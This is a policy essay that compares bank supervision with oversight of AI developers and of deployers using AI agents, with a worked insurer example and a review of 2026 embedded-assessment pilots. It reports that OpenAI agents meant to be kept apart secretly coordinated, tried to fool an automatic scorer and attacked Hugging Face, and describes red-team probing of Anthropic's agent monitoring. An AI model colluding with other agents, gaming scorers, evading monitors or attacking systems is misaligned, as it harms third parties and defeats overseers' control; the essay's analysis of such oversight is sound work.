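A home supervisor that learns a bank is short of cash has a reason not to tell the host supervisors. They may order the bank's local operations to keep their money in the country (ring-fencing), and the bank will then run out sooner. A host that finds heavy losses also has a reason to stay quiet, because the parent might abandon the local business. D'Hulster (2011), in *Cross border banking supervision*, concludes that cooperation breaks down as a bank weakens unless the countries have already agreed how to close it and share the losses. If that is right, better meetings between supervisors will not solve the problem without such an agreement.

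Some evidence suggests that national interest affects supervisors' decisions. The economist Thorsten Beck (2025) describes a study of interventions in failing banks. It measured how late supervisors acted by the cost of insuring against the bank's default at that moment. Supervisors acted later when more of a bank's deposits and loans were abroad, and sooner when more of its shareholders were abroad. Letting a weak bank carry on mostly benefits its shareholders, while depositors and borrowers bear much of the cost if it fails. International banks may also take longer to assess, but that would not explain why supervisors acted sooner when more shareholders were abroad.

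Small host countries are in a particularly weak position. In 2017 the Italian bank UniCredit had 24% of the market in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but its business there made up only 0.4% of its balance sheet. Bosnian supervisors badly needed information from the home supervisor, which had little reason to pay attention to the bank's Bosnian business.

### BCCI and the Icelandic banks

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company and one main bank in Luxembourg, another main bank in the Cayman Islands, and managers who worked largely in London. Until 1987 the two banks had different auditors, so nobody checked the whole group. A college of British, Luxembourg, Spanish and Swiss supervisors first met in May 1988, after BCCI had appointed a single auditor, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament.

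BCCI's supervisory college met for three years without stopping the bank. Luxembourg was formally the home supervisor of a group that did nearly all its business elsewhere. Regulators closed BCCI on 5 July 1991, after its auditor reported huge fraud, and Foot writes in *Dirty Money* that a million people suffered. An official inquiry, which Parliament debated (Hansard, 1992), concluded that the Bank of England had not investigated BCCI as rigorously as the bank's poor reputation warranted. BCCI's managers were also deceiving everyone, so sharing information sooner might not have exposed them. In 1992 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, said that host supervisors could turn away a bank if no home supervisor could oversee the whole group.

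The Icelandic bank Landsbanki had a home supervisor that seemed capable, but the bank was too big for the country. Its branches in Britain and the Netherlands, which took deposits under the name Icesave, had more customers than Iceland had people. A branch is legally part of the parent bank, so Iceland was responsible for supervising these branches and for insuring their deposits up to a limit.

When Landsbanki failed in October 2008, Iceland protected deposits at home, but its insurance fund could not pay the foreign customers. Britain froze the bank's assets under an anti-terrorism law, and the British and Dutch governments repaid savers themselves. Nout Wellink, then head of the Dutch central bank, later accused Icelandic officials of lying about the banks' health. Another Icelandic bank, Kaupthing, ran its British savings business through a subsidiary, a separate company that Britain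 supervised. British authorities therefore had the legal power to move those deposits to another bank within a day, and they needed much less help from Iceland.

### How a college works

The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014) put the home supervisor in charge of choosing a college's members, setting its agenda and recording what the members agree to do. When choosing members, the home supervisor should look for host supervisors that oversee a large part of the banking group, and also consider those from countries where the bank matters to the local economy. The second criterion would help a country like Bosnia.

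Members tend to share less as a college grows. Some banks therefore have a core college, where a few supervisors discuss detailed material such as capital plans, and a wider one that receives more general information. Members sign confidentiality agreements, but these can't override national privacy laws. The core colleges of the largest banks should meet in person at least once a year and stay in touch between meetings.

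For a joint risk assessment, host supervisors contribute their local findings and the home supervisor combines them into a view of the whole group. Some members have also inspected a bank's internal models together. But a college generally doesn't make decisions, and each supervisor remains responsible for its own part of the bank. In the European Union, however, college members can jointly decide a bank's capital and liquidity requirements.

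The largest banks also have a crisis management group, which plans for their failure. The Basel Committee admits that it is not always clear when responsibility should pass from the college to this group. Host supervisors outside the group depend on the home supervisor for updates, but D'Hulster would expect the home supervisor to share less at this stage.

In 2015 the Basel Committee identified problems with how supervisory colleges shared information, assessed risks jointly and prepared for crises. Its *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) found improvement in all three. According to the accompanying announcement (Basel Committee, 2017), colleges still faced legal limits on sharing information, too few staff, and different expectations between home and host supervisors. The committee that made these assessments is itself made up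 of supervisors. No large international bank had collapsed since the 2015 review, so the improved crisis plans had not faced a serious test.

### Whether cooperation makes banks safer

Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2022), in *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, studied cooperation agreements among 93 countries. Banks whose foreign operations fell under more of these agreements were generally more stable, especially where supervisors were strict and had good information. In a later summary, Beck wrote that the benefit appeared only at the smaller international banks.

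One reason may be that the biggest banks have more places to move their risks. *Cooperation Externalities* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022) reports that the average agreement covered only 41% of the foreign countries where the affected banks had subsidiaries. For example, after Britain signed agreements with Ireland, Poland and Romania in 2009, the share of the Royal Bank of Scotland's foreign assets outside Argentina that were under an agreement rose from 0.1% to 93%. The bank then had a reason to take risks through its Argentine subsidiary instead.

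To see whether banks did this, the researchers compared subsidiaries in the same country whose parents also shared a home country. The only relevant difference was how much of the rest of each group the agreements covered. Subsidiaries increased their lending when their sister companies had come under closer supervision, and they also borrowed more heavily. The published version, *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner), estimates that this distorted a country's foreign lending by 21% on average.

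A later paper by the same team found that the extra lending went mainly to good firms, so it may not be all bad, although the earlier work had found a stronger shift for riskier loans. The researchers could not reliably tell colleges from simpler arrangements, so they counted any kind of agreement, and their results do not show how much colleges in particular achieve.

A company could move AI agents far more easily than a bank can move its lending. If supervisors in five countries started to share information about an insurer's agents, the insurer could try out its least tested agent in a sixth. The college should therefore ask for a list of every country where the agents act, including countries with no seat in the college.

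### One supervisor for several countries

The European Central Bank (ECB) goes further than a supervisory college because it makes the main supervisory decisions itself. Beck cites studies in which banks that came under ECB supervision held more capital, relied less on short-term market funding and lent less to very risky firms. Some of these changes may have been temporary preparation for the ECB's asset check.

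A central supervisor still needs people who know the local banks. In a model by Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2021), a central agency sets tougher standards but relies on local supervisors for information, and banks comply less. This fits the finding that banks' risk models became less informative under the ECB.

Beck and Wagner argue that a shared supervisor makes most sense when failures in one country do a lot of damage in others and the countries want similar things. A faulty AI model could do damage in many countries at once, but governments disagree about privacy, how many wrong decisions to accept and who should control the technology. A college is therefore a more realistic place to start than a shared supervisor.

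### A German insurer with customers in Brazil

Suppose the insurer whose agents settle storm claims is German. It rents an American developer's model, which runs in a data centre in Ireland, and its agents also settle claims for a subsidiary in Brazil. Four authorities would have good reason to join its supervisory college.

| Authority | Role | What it could share | What it might have to withhold |
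|---|---|---|---|
| BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor | Supervises the insurer and leads the college | Agents' permissions, examination findings, error rates by country | Confidential findings, unless Brazil protects them as strictly as EU law does |
| Susep, Brazil's insurance supervisor | Supervises the subsidiary | Complaints and wrongly refused claims | Customers' files |
| The EU's overseer of the cloud company | Oversees the firm that runs the data centre | Outages and security weaknesses | Details of the cloud company's other customers |
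| The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Tests the developer's models | Known faults in the model | Secret test results and anything its agreement with the developer protects |

BaFin should lead the college because the insurer's managers in Germany choose the agents' tools and limits. Ireland's financial supervisor would not need a seat, because the insurer sells nothing there.

Brazil would be in much the same position as Bosnia. Say it accounts for 2% of the insurer's claims. After the March update, the agents misread repair quotes in Portuguese and wrongly refuse 10% of Brazilian claims, while the rate elsewhere stays at 1%. The rate for the whole company is then

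0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.18%.

BaFin might dismiss a rise in wrong refusals from 1% to 1.18% as noise. Susep would see ten times as many wrong refusals but might not know that the model had changed. Together they could find the cause by comparing error rates by country and model version, without exchanging customer files.

An annual meeting would be far too slow, so the members should agree to report serious faults within a day. Susep should not have to wait for BaFin before stopping the agents from deciding Brazilian claims. Stopping them in Brazil would do less harm than ring-fencing a bank, because it would take no money away from German customers.

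If the model failed everywhere, though, the two supervisors would compete for the insurer's human adjusters. D'Hulster advises settling such conflicts beforehand, which would be easy here. Of the insurer's 20,000 claims a day, 400 would come from Brazil, and about 40 of those would be urgent. One adjuster could handle those 40 in a day, so BaFin could promise in advance that urgent Brazilian claims would get the same priority as German ones.

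The college's membership could easily grow. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes agents that may rely on outside data providers, payment services and other agents, each with its own suppliers. If the college invited an authority for every link in this chain, it would become too big for members to share sensitive information. A small core of members could instead consult other authorities when a fault involves them.

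A college for one insurer would also struggle to spot a failure shared by insurers that use the same model. The Basel Committee says bank colleges were never meant to be the main place for coordinating policy on the whole financial system. If ten insurers each had a college, their lead supervisors would need to pool error rates for each model version.

### What exists for AI now

The closest thing to a supervisory college for AI models is a network of government testing institutes, which began in November 2024 with members including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. In July 2025 it published its third joint testing exercise, the first on agents. The institutes tested whether agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks, and ran part of the exercise in nine languages. They aimed to improve their testing methods, not to approve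 or rank models. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that also suggests a scientific role rather than a supervisory one.

Testing in several languages might have caught the fault in Brazil. But the network cannot inspect an insurer or order anyone to fix a model, and Brazil was not a founding member. A home government can also stop a host country from testing a model, as happened when the Fable order cut off Britain's institute in the middle of its tests.

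The EU has stronger powers over technology suppliers under DORA. In November 2025 the three European financial authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but not OpenAI or Anthropic. One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier, and a joint examination team with staff from national supervisors carries out much of it. The authorities can demand documents, inspect sites and fine a supplier that refuses.

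Their recommendations are not binding. A supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not, and as a last resort national supervisors can make financial firms stop using the supplier. In the insurer's case, the team could examine the cloud company in Ireland, but it could inspect premises in the United States only if the company consented and the American authorities did not object. Even so, joint examination teams are a better model for supervising agents than the testing network, because they have a legal right to information and a clear leader.

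Thomas favours a long-run plan from Google under which each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. This mutual recognition would reduce duplicate testing, but the studies of banks give some reason for caution, because a home authority may worry less about harm abroad. For example, an American test might cover cyberattacks rigorously but never include a Brazilian repair quote.

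In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) suggest that Britain rely on credible foreign assurances where it can but, as a safeguard, keep the power to act in an emergency against systems that could foreseeably do it substantial harm. Brazil would need the same power. Also, if Susep recognised a test of the model, it would learn nothing from that test about the tool for changing bank details that the insurer added in May.

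### Open-weight models and rivalry with China

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the models. If the German insurer ran such a model on its own computers, its college would be simpler, because BaFin and Susep could examine everything without involving an American developer or an Irish data centre. But no supervisor could make the developer withdraw a faulty version from everyone who had copied it, and criminals running the model would not submit to examination.

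Thomas proposes a public register of open-weight models that have passed American tests. Companies could deploy only those models, and they would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. Caputo and colleagues would offer developers free testing to encourage them to take part. Both ideas would help a college supervise law-abiding deployers, though examiners would still have to check that the insurer was running the registered version.

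Many widely used open-weight models come from China, which makes it harder to bring the developer's home authority into the college. Thomas argues that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company test the hacking abilities of a model like Mythos. Suspicion would probably also keep Chinese and American officials from showing each other their most worrying results.

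Some cooperation is still possible. China belongs to the Basel Committee, and its supervisors have run colleges for its largest banks. The two countries could exchange reports of ordinary faults even if they never tested dangerous abilities together. A warning that one version of a model misreads Portuguese repair quotes, for example, would reveal no military secrets. Until they exchange such reports, a supervisor whose insurers use Chinese models will have to test those models itself or share the work with other countries that use them.

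## The first on-site examination of AI companies and of AI agents in banks

Government testing institutes have no right to enter and inspect AI companies, but in 2026 a few private evaluators went in by invitation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment. Outside evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee would, usually while working in its offices.

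Before that, outsiders had mostly tested models remotely, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to benefit from this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But a test of a finished model can't show how well a developer monitors the agents it uses internally.

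### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March, David Rein of METR spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its own agents. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. According to METR (2026), Rein found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a model with harmful aims within days or weeks, but not every attack.

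Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some of Rein's colleagues at METR saw a redacted version. METR published more of the findings in May. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public account describes no formal procedure for what happens if Anthropic refuses to fix something.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents it meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know this was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

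OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that a mistake had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer.

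The investigators had planned to stay for two days. On their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they noted in a draft that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set of 1,196. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's infrastructure themselves. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they expect the agents made errors nobody caught.

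OpenAI also decided which dates the investigation would cover. Its agents had been using similar message boards since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators had to leave both out. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes. A bank examiner who found one hidden loan would also ask whether there were others and why the bank's controls had missed it.

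METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, it removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators stand by those conclusions, but say they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

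These two visits show that outsiders can do such work inside an AI company and learn things the public did not know, but they can't show how often it would succeed. Even if every visit had the same chance of finding something important, two successes in two attempts would be statistically compatible with a chance as low as 22% (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The companies also chose what to give the outsiders access to, and at OpenAI there was certain to be something to find. Testing whether such visits reduce later incidents would require a comparison group like those in the studies of bank examinations.

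### What the chief executives promised

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host outside evaluators permanently. One of the company's researchers had just resigned with a warning about human extinction. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures. They could publish key findings about risks, incidents and the access they had received, without editorial control by Anthropic.

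Charnock and colleagues add that the evaluators would have permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. The company could redact commercially sensitive material but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment, which suggests that this distinction may be hard to maintain.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly followed with a pledge of "employee level" access for independent evaluators.

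### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have different jobs:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will publish two reports.
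- Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks on site. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
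- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also says the agreements fall short of the pledge. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. An assessor with less access than an employee might have to ask, and explain why, before following an unexpected lead. OpenAI could fairly reply that few employees can see everything either. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators the same access as staff who do similar work, which is less than access to everything in the company.

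The rule on conversations with employees is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but it could also keep a true account out of the report if no document supported it. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know about the gap.

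Goodfire's position is less independent than the others'. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should not treat it as an examination.

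### Seven choices in designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, two months before OpenAI's agreements. They set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle.

| Question | What the paper recommends | What OpenAI has agreed |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on them, and model alignment (whether models behave as intended) | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, divided among the assessors |
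| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the access of internal risk staff | From selected systems, data and staff |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| When do they come? | They are always there, with extra investigations after serious incidents | For an agreed pilot |
| What terms protect both sides? | Written terms on access, security, independence and legal protection | Protocols on scope, security, disputes and conflicts of interest |
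| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | Two reports from Apollo, with redactions of confidential information |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | A procedure for oversight and disputes |

The answer on timing affects how much the other answers matter. If a company can choose when to invite evaluators, it may invite them when it expects good results. A fixed schedule removes that choice but gives the company time to prepare. Unannounced visits, which food and drug inspectors use, would help with both problems, but an AI company might need to arrange security checks and supervised workspaces at short notice.

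Continuous presence avoids most of these difficulties. Evaluators could see changes as they happen and check whether a repair still works a month later. They might also grow too sympathetic to their hosts, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that peers who work elsewhere review their findings from time to time. The case for continuous presence rests on reasoning and on examples from other industries, such as nuclear power, where American regulators station at least two inspectors at each plant. The studies of banks measured how often examiners came and how many hours they worked, rather than continuous presence itself. Few organisations are qualified to assess AI developers, and a permanent team at one company would leave fewer people for the rest.

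### Auditors by 31 December

On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the voluntary pact that President Trump sought in September. They followed a meeting with the six companies that had signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

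Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The first deadline will be easy to check, but meeting it will show only that a company has hired an auditor. A company could meet it equally well with an auditor who reads documents the company selects or with one who works on site with access to its systems. OpenAI has presented its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If they do, the accord requires less than Altman promised.

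State law does a little more to compel outside review. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety requirements, according to Charnock and colleagues. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of AI. Neither provision gives evaluators a continuing presence inside the company.

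### How the assessors compare with bank examiners

| | Bank examiners | Assessors in the 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | The law | An agreement with the company |
| Time on site | All year at the largest banks | From six days to four months |
| Payment | A public agency employs them | METR took no fee at OpenAI but accepted free use of its models |
| Confidentiality | Most findings stay secret | Assessors publish reports, after redactions |
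| Power to compel change | Findings, orders, fines and removal of executives | None beyond persuasion and publicity |

The pilots are also small. Six people from Apollo will work for four months, a total of two person-years. A New York Fed team at one of the largest banks supplied about twelve person-years in 2014. Rein's assessment took about 15 working days.

The assessors' lack of legal power did not obviously slow Anthropic down. Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix one of the problems Rein found, whereas ordinary findings at the largest banks supervised by the New York Fed took 1.4 years on average to close. This comparison favours Anthropic, because correcting a software fault is much quicker than reorganising a bank's risk management. Legal power would matter more for an expensive repair, such as one that delayed a profitable model. Nobody has yet published a case in which embedded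 assessors demanded such a repair and the company refused, so the pilots provide no evidence about how that dispute would end.

Assessors are better than examiners at publishing their findings, which lets other companies learn from a mistake and lets readers judge the assessors. A public agency could combine this openness with an examiner's powers. It would give outside assessors a legal right of entry, receive their unredacted findings and order repairs, and the assessors would publish everything that was safe to release.

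### Banks that already use agents

Banks that deploy AI agents already have examiners, who don't need to negotiate access. The Singaporean bank DBS, for example, reports that its agents draft credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. In the United States, the gap is in the standards examiners can apply.

American supervisors have long expected banks to manage model risk, the danger of losing money because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. For example, a bank that uses a statistical model to score loan applications should have it tested by people who did not build it. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued new guidance on model risk (SR 26-2) that excludes generative and agentic AI. Hsu and colleagues report that, under the guidance, banks are to use their broader risk management for these systems. They accept that this gives banks flexibility but say it leaves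 a gap in supervisors' expectations.

Examiners can still supervise agents even though the guidance leaves them out. They can ask, for example, who approved an agent's credentials as part of checking whether management controls the bank's risks. But the rule that took effect in November makes this supervision harder to enforce. Unless a bank has broken a law, a finding now depends on generally accepted standards of prudence, and it is hard to say what those standards are for agents. Because findings are confidential, outsiders can't tell how examiners are dealing with this problem.

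Singapore's central bank has been more specific. In July 2026, the bank and a group of companies published a model for controlling financial agents in which software checks an agent's identity, authority and limits before each action and keeps a log that is hard to alter. Hsu and colleagues consider this more prescriptive than their own proposal, which records the controls a firm has chosen and tests whether they are real.

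### A reliability profile

Hsu and colleagues propose a record called an Agent Reliability Profile. It records only the claim that the agent works reliably with a stated amount of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action, and under stated controls. A test can disprove each part of this claim.

The first part is the autonomy tier, which runs from T0 (no power to act) to T4 (no prior approval). Evidence determines the tier, even when the settings indicate a different one. At T2 a person must approve every material action, so reviewers should take time to decide and sometimes reject an action. If they approve everything by reflex, the agent is really at T3.

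The second part is the operating domain, which covers the task, the data, the customers, the country and the consequences of failure. An agent should notice when a case falls outside its domain and then stop or ask for help.

The third lists the permitted and prohibited actions. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. The classes start with reading a file, and payments, changes to access rights and the creation of other agents come towards the end.

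The fourth part covers the controls around the agent. The authors list 55, such as spending caps, approval steps and a tested kill switch.

A profile also sets floors, which are minimum results an agent must meet however well it performs elsewhere. An agent that completes 99% of its tasks would still fail if it attempted a forbidden payment.

There are three levels of assurance. At Level 1 the firm compiles the profile from its own documents and settings, without testing anything. At Level 2 it tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3 a qualified outsider runs the tests. Each of the four parts can have a different level, and the headline level is the lowest:

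headline level = min(autonomy, domain, actions, controls).

Suppose an outsider has tested the insurer's list of permitted actions (Level 3), the insurer has done its own tests of autonomy and domain (Level 2), and only documents support the controls (Level 1). The headline level is then Level 1, the lowest of the three. This stops a firm from advertising one impressive test while the rest of its evidence is weak.

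### The insurer's profile

The entries below show a possible profile for the agents that settle storm claims in Germany. The figures for the minimum results are illustrative.

| Part of the profile | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment | The model version from January, its tools and credentials, with the head of claims accountable |
| Autonomy | T4 for claims up to $5,000; software passes larger claims to an adjuster |
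| Domain | Storm damage to insured homes in Germany, with documents in German |
| Permitted actions | Read policies and photographs, compare prices, write notes, notify customers, close claims, pay up to $5,000 |
| Prohibited actions | Pay more than $5,000, change bank details, alter permissions, create other agents |
| Controls | Payment limit enforced outside the agent, a $2 million nightly cap, a log of every tool use, a tested kill switch, and a daily recheck of 50 random claims |
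| Floors | No attempted payment to an unapproved account; no more than 1% of valid claims refused; at least 99% of out-of-domain test claims passed to a person |
| Assurance | Level 2 |
| Validity | One month, or until a material change |

The March update, the tool added in May and the credentials issued in September would each have voided this profile or required new tests. Using the agents in Brazil would need a separate profile because Portuguese repair quotes are outside the domain.

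This helps only if somebody notices the change. The engineer who added the bank-details tool in May might never have read the profile. Hsu and colleagues want the list of invalidating changes to be machine-readable, so the insurer could check the agents' live settings for those changes every night and suspend the agents' payment credentials if it finds one. Examiners could then test the system by asking the insurer to add a harmless unauthorised tool and measuring how long the system takes to detect it.

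For claims above $5,000, the agents prepare a payment and an adjuster approves it, which should count as T2. To check that the approval is real, the insurer could use a test described by Hsu and colleagues, in which it shows adjusters incorrect proposals and blocks the payments before any money moves. If the adjusters caught 30 out of 50, the best estimate of their catch rate would be 60%, with a plausible range of about 46% to 72%. That would be worrying, because the insurer relies on this control for its largest payments. Hsu and colleagues warn that such tests need safeguards to prevent firms from using them to punish staff.

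The classes of action also understate the risk of the bank-details tool. They treat updating a customer's record as an internal change that is easy to reverse. A wrong account number is easy to correct, but money an agent has already sent to that account may be gone. Hsu and colleagues recognise that several agents together can do things that none could do alone. A single agent can create the same danger by combining two permitted actions, so the insurer should prohibit this tool by name rather than rely on its class.

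Profiles also leave out some harms because they cover operational reliability, while other rules cover fairness and compliance with consumer law. The insurer could meet its 1% limit on wrong refusals overall and still refuse far more claims from one group of customers, so examiners would need to look at refusals separately.

If several insurers file profiles in the same format, their supervisor could quickly find every deployment that uses a faulty model version. Agents within one firm can also share a fault when they are built on the same internal platform. Hsu and colleagues would give that platform its own profile, setting the most that any agent on it can do. A breach of that limit would void the profiles of all the platform's agents at once.

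Nobody has yet shown that profiles predict or prevent incidents. The plan is to check first whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words, and to stop later if profiles cost too much or do not help anyone make decisions. Cost could well be a problem at Level 3, since monthly expiry would mean 12 outside tests a year for each agent. Automated tests between less frequent visits would be more realistic.

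Hsu and colleagues also leave open who would qualify as an independent assessor and how to handle conflicts of interest. If the insurer chose and paid its own assessor, that assessor would have the same reason to be lenient as the factory auditors in Gujarat had. An insurance supervisor could instead assign assessors from a pool and use its own examiners to check that the profiles match the agents in use.

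## How AI agents differ from banks, and whom a supervisor should examine

A reliability profile gives examiners something to check, but a government still has to decide whether to send examiners, and to which companies. Most people who want to extend bank supervision to AI have developers in mind. Their argument applies less well to a deployer like the insurer whose agents settle storm claims.

### The argument for supervising AI

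Wills would start with a law that forbids companies from training the most computationally demanding models unless they accept supervision. At first, supervisors would mostly collect regular reports, observe meetings and pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious danger, they could delay a release, demand changes or revoke a licence. Wills thinks this suits a field where many of the worst risks are still speculative, because the government can learn about them before it writes rigid rules.

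Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), argues that a government should use supervision only if supervision could achieve its goal, no other kind of regulation can, and the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion. Wills concludes that supervising the leading developers meets these conditions.

Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) made a similar case in The Wall Street Journal in May. They argued that banks are too complex to govern by legislation alone, too important to leave to the market and too changeable for one-time approval. They consider bank supervision the best model for overseeing the leading AI companies. They suggest that industry fees could pay for the supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily politics.

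The statistical studies suggest that banks would not be safer without supervisors. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post attacking the article, argues that supervisors missed a basic mismatch between short-term borrowing and long-term lending at the banks that failed in 2023. That is partly true, but one set of failures can't show that removing supervisors would make banks safer.

These arguments rely on the premises that AI companies are complex, change quickly, can game fixed rules, could do great harm, and are few enough to watch closely.

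### Where the premises hold

Developers are at least as complex as banks, since even their own researchers can't fully explain how their models work. The insurer is easier to understand, because an examiner can list its agents' tools, permissions and payment limits, but the model it rents is difficult. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) points out that neither a bank nor its regulator can fully inspect a rented model. It proposes that examiners look at the deployment instead, and ask what limits the firm set, how often staff overrode the system and how far its behaviour has drifted.

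Rapid change is a problem with both kinds of company. A developer can update a model that thousands of firms use, and the insurer changed its agents' powers in May and again in September while the model stayed the same.

Both can also game fixed rules. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that a developer could keep a model just below a legal limit on training computation, because there are many ways to count it. For example, it is unclear whether to include the computation used to generate training data. An insurer has little reason to hide overpayments, which cost it money, but wrong refusals save it money, so examiners should be most suspicious of its figures on refusals.

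The stakes vary more among deployers than among developers. A hospital or a payments company could do serious harm with an agent, while a shop whose agent drafts product descriptions probably could not. Developers deploy agents too. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, within a few weeks of one another (LawAI, 2026). These incidents fell well short of a catastrophe, but they involved some of the most capable organisations in the field.

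The last premise clearly fails for deployers. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, but far more companies deploy agents.

By Wills's test, supervision is much easier to justify for developers than for deployers. Ordinary law may be enough for most deployers, because a customer harmed by an agent's mistake can complain, sue or go elsewhere. But ordinary law works badly when customers can't see the mistake or nobody can reverse it. For example, a homeowner may never learn that a model update caused a refusal, rather than the condition of the roof.

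### How the differences affect an examiner's methods

The harms that agents cause have no common unit like money. This weakens capital requirements and also any single overall rating, because good results on several measures could hide a dangerous result on another. A reliability profile avoids that problem by setting a separate floor for each measure, but examiners still have to judge which harm to deal with first.

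There is also no agreed measure of how safe a model is. Bank capital is an imperfect measure of safety, as SVB showed, but economists can compare it with a long history of failures. A safety rating for developers would depend much more on opinion. For deployers, examiners can look at results. Juneja and Sane argue that judging a firm by its results works only if people can observe those results, trace them to a cause and reverse them, and that with AI, whether people can do so depends on how engineers build the system. A supervisor should therefore first require the insurer to record which model version decided each claim and to keep a tested procedure for restoring the previous version.

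Agents running on the same model often make the same mistakes, whereas two loan officers tend to make different ones. Juneja and Sane suggest that supervisors collect test cases from incidents, complaints and examinations, and run them on every important deployment. A fault that appears at one insurer would then become a test for all the others, which makes horizontal examinations much more productive.

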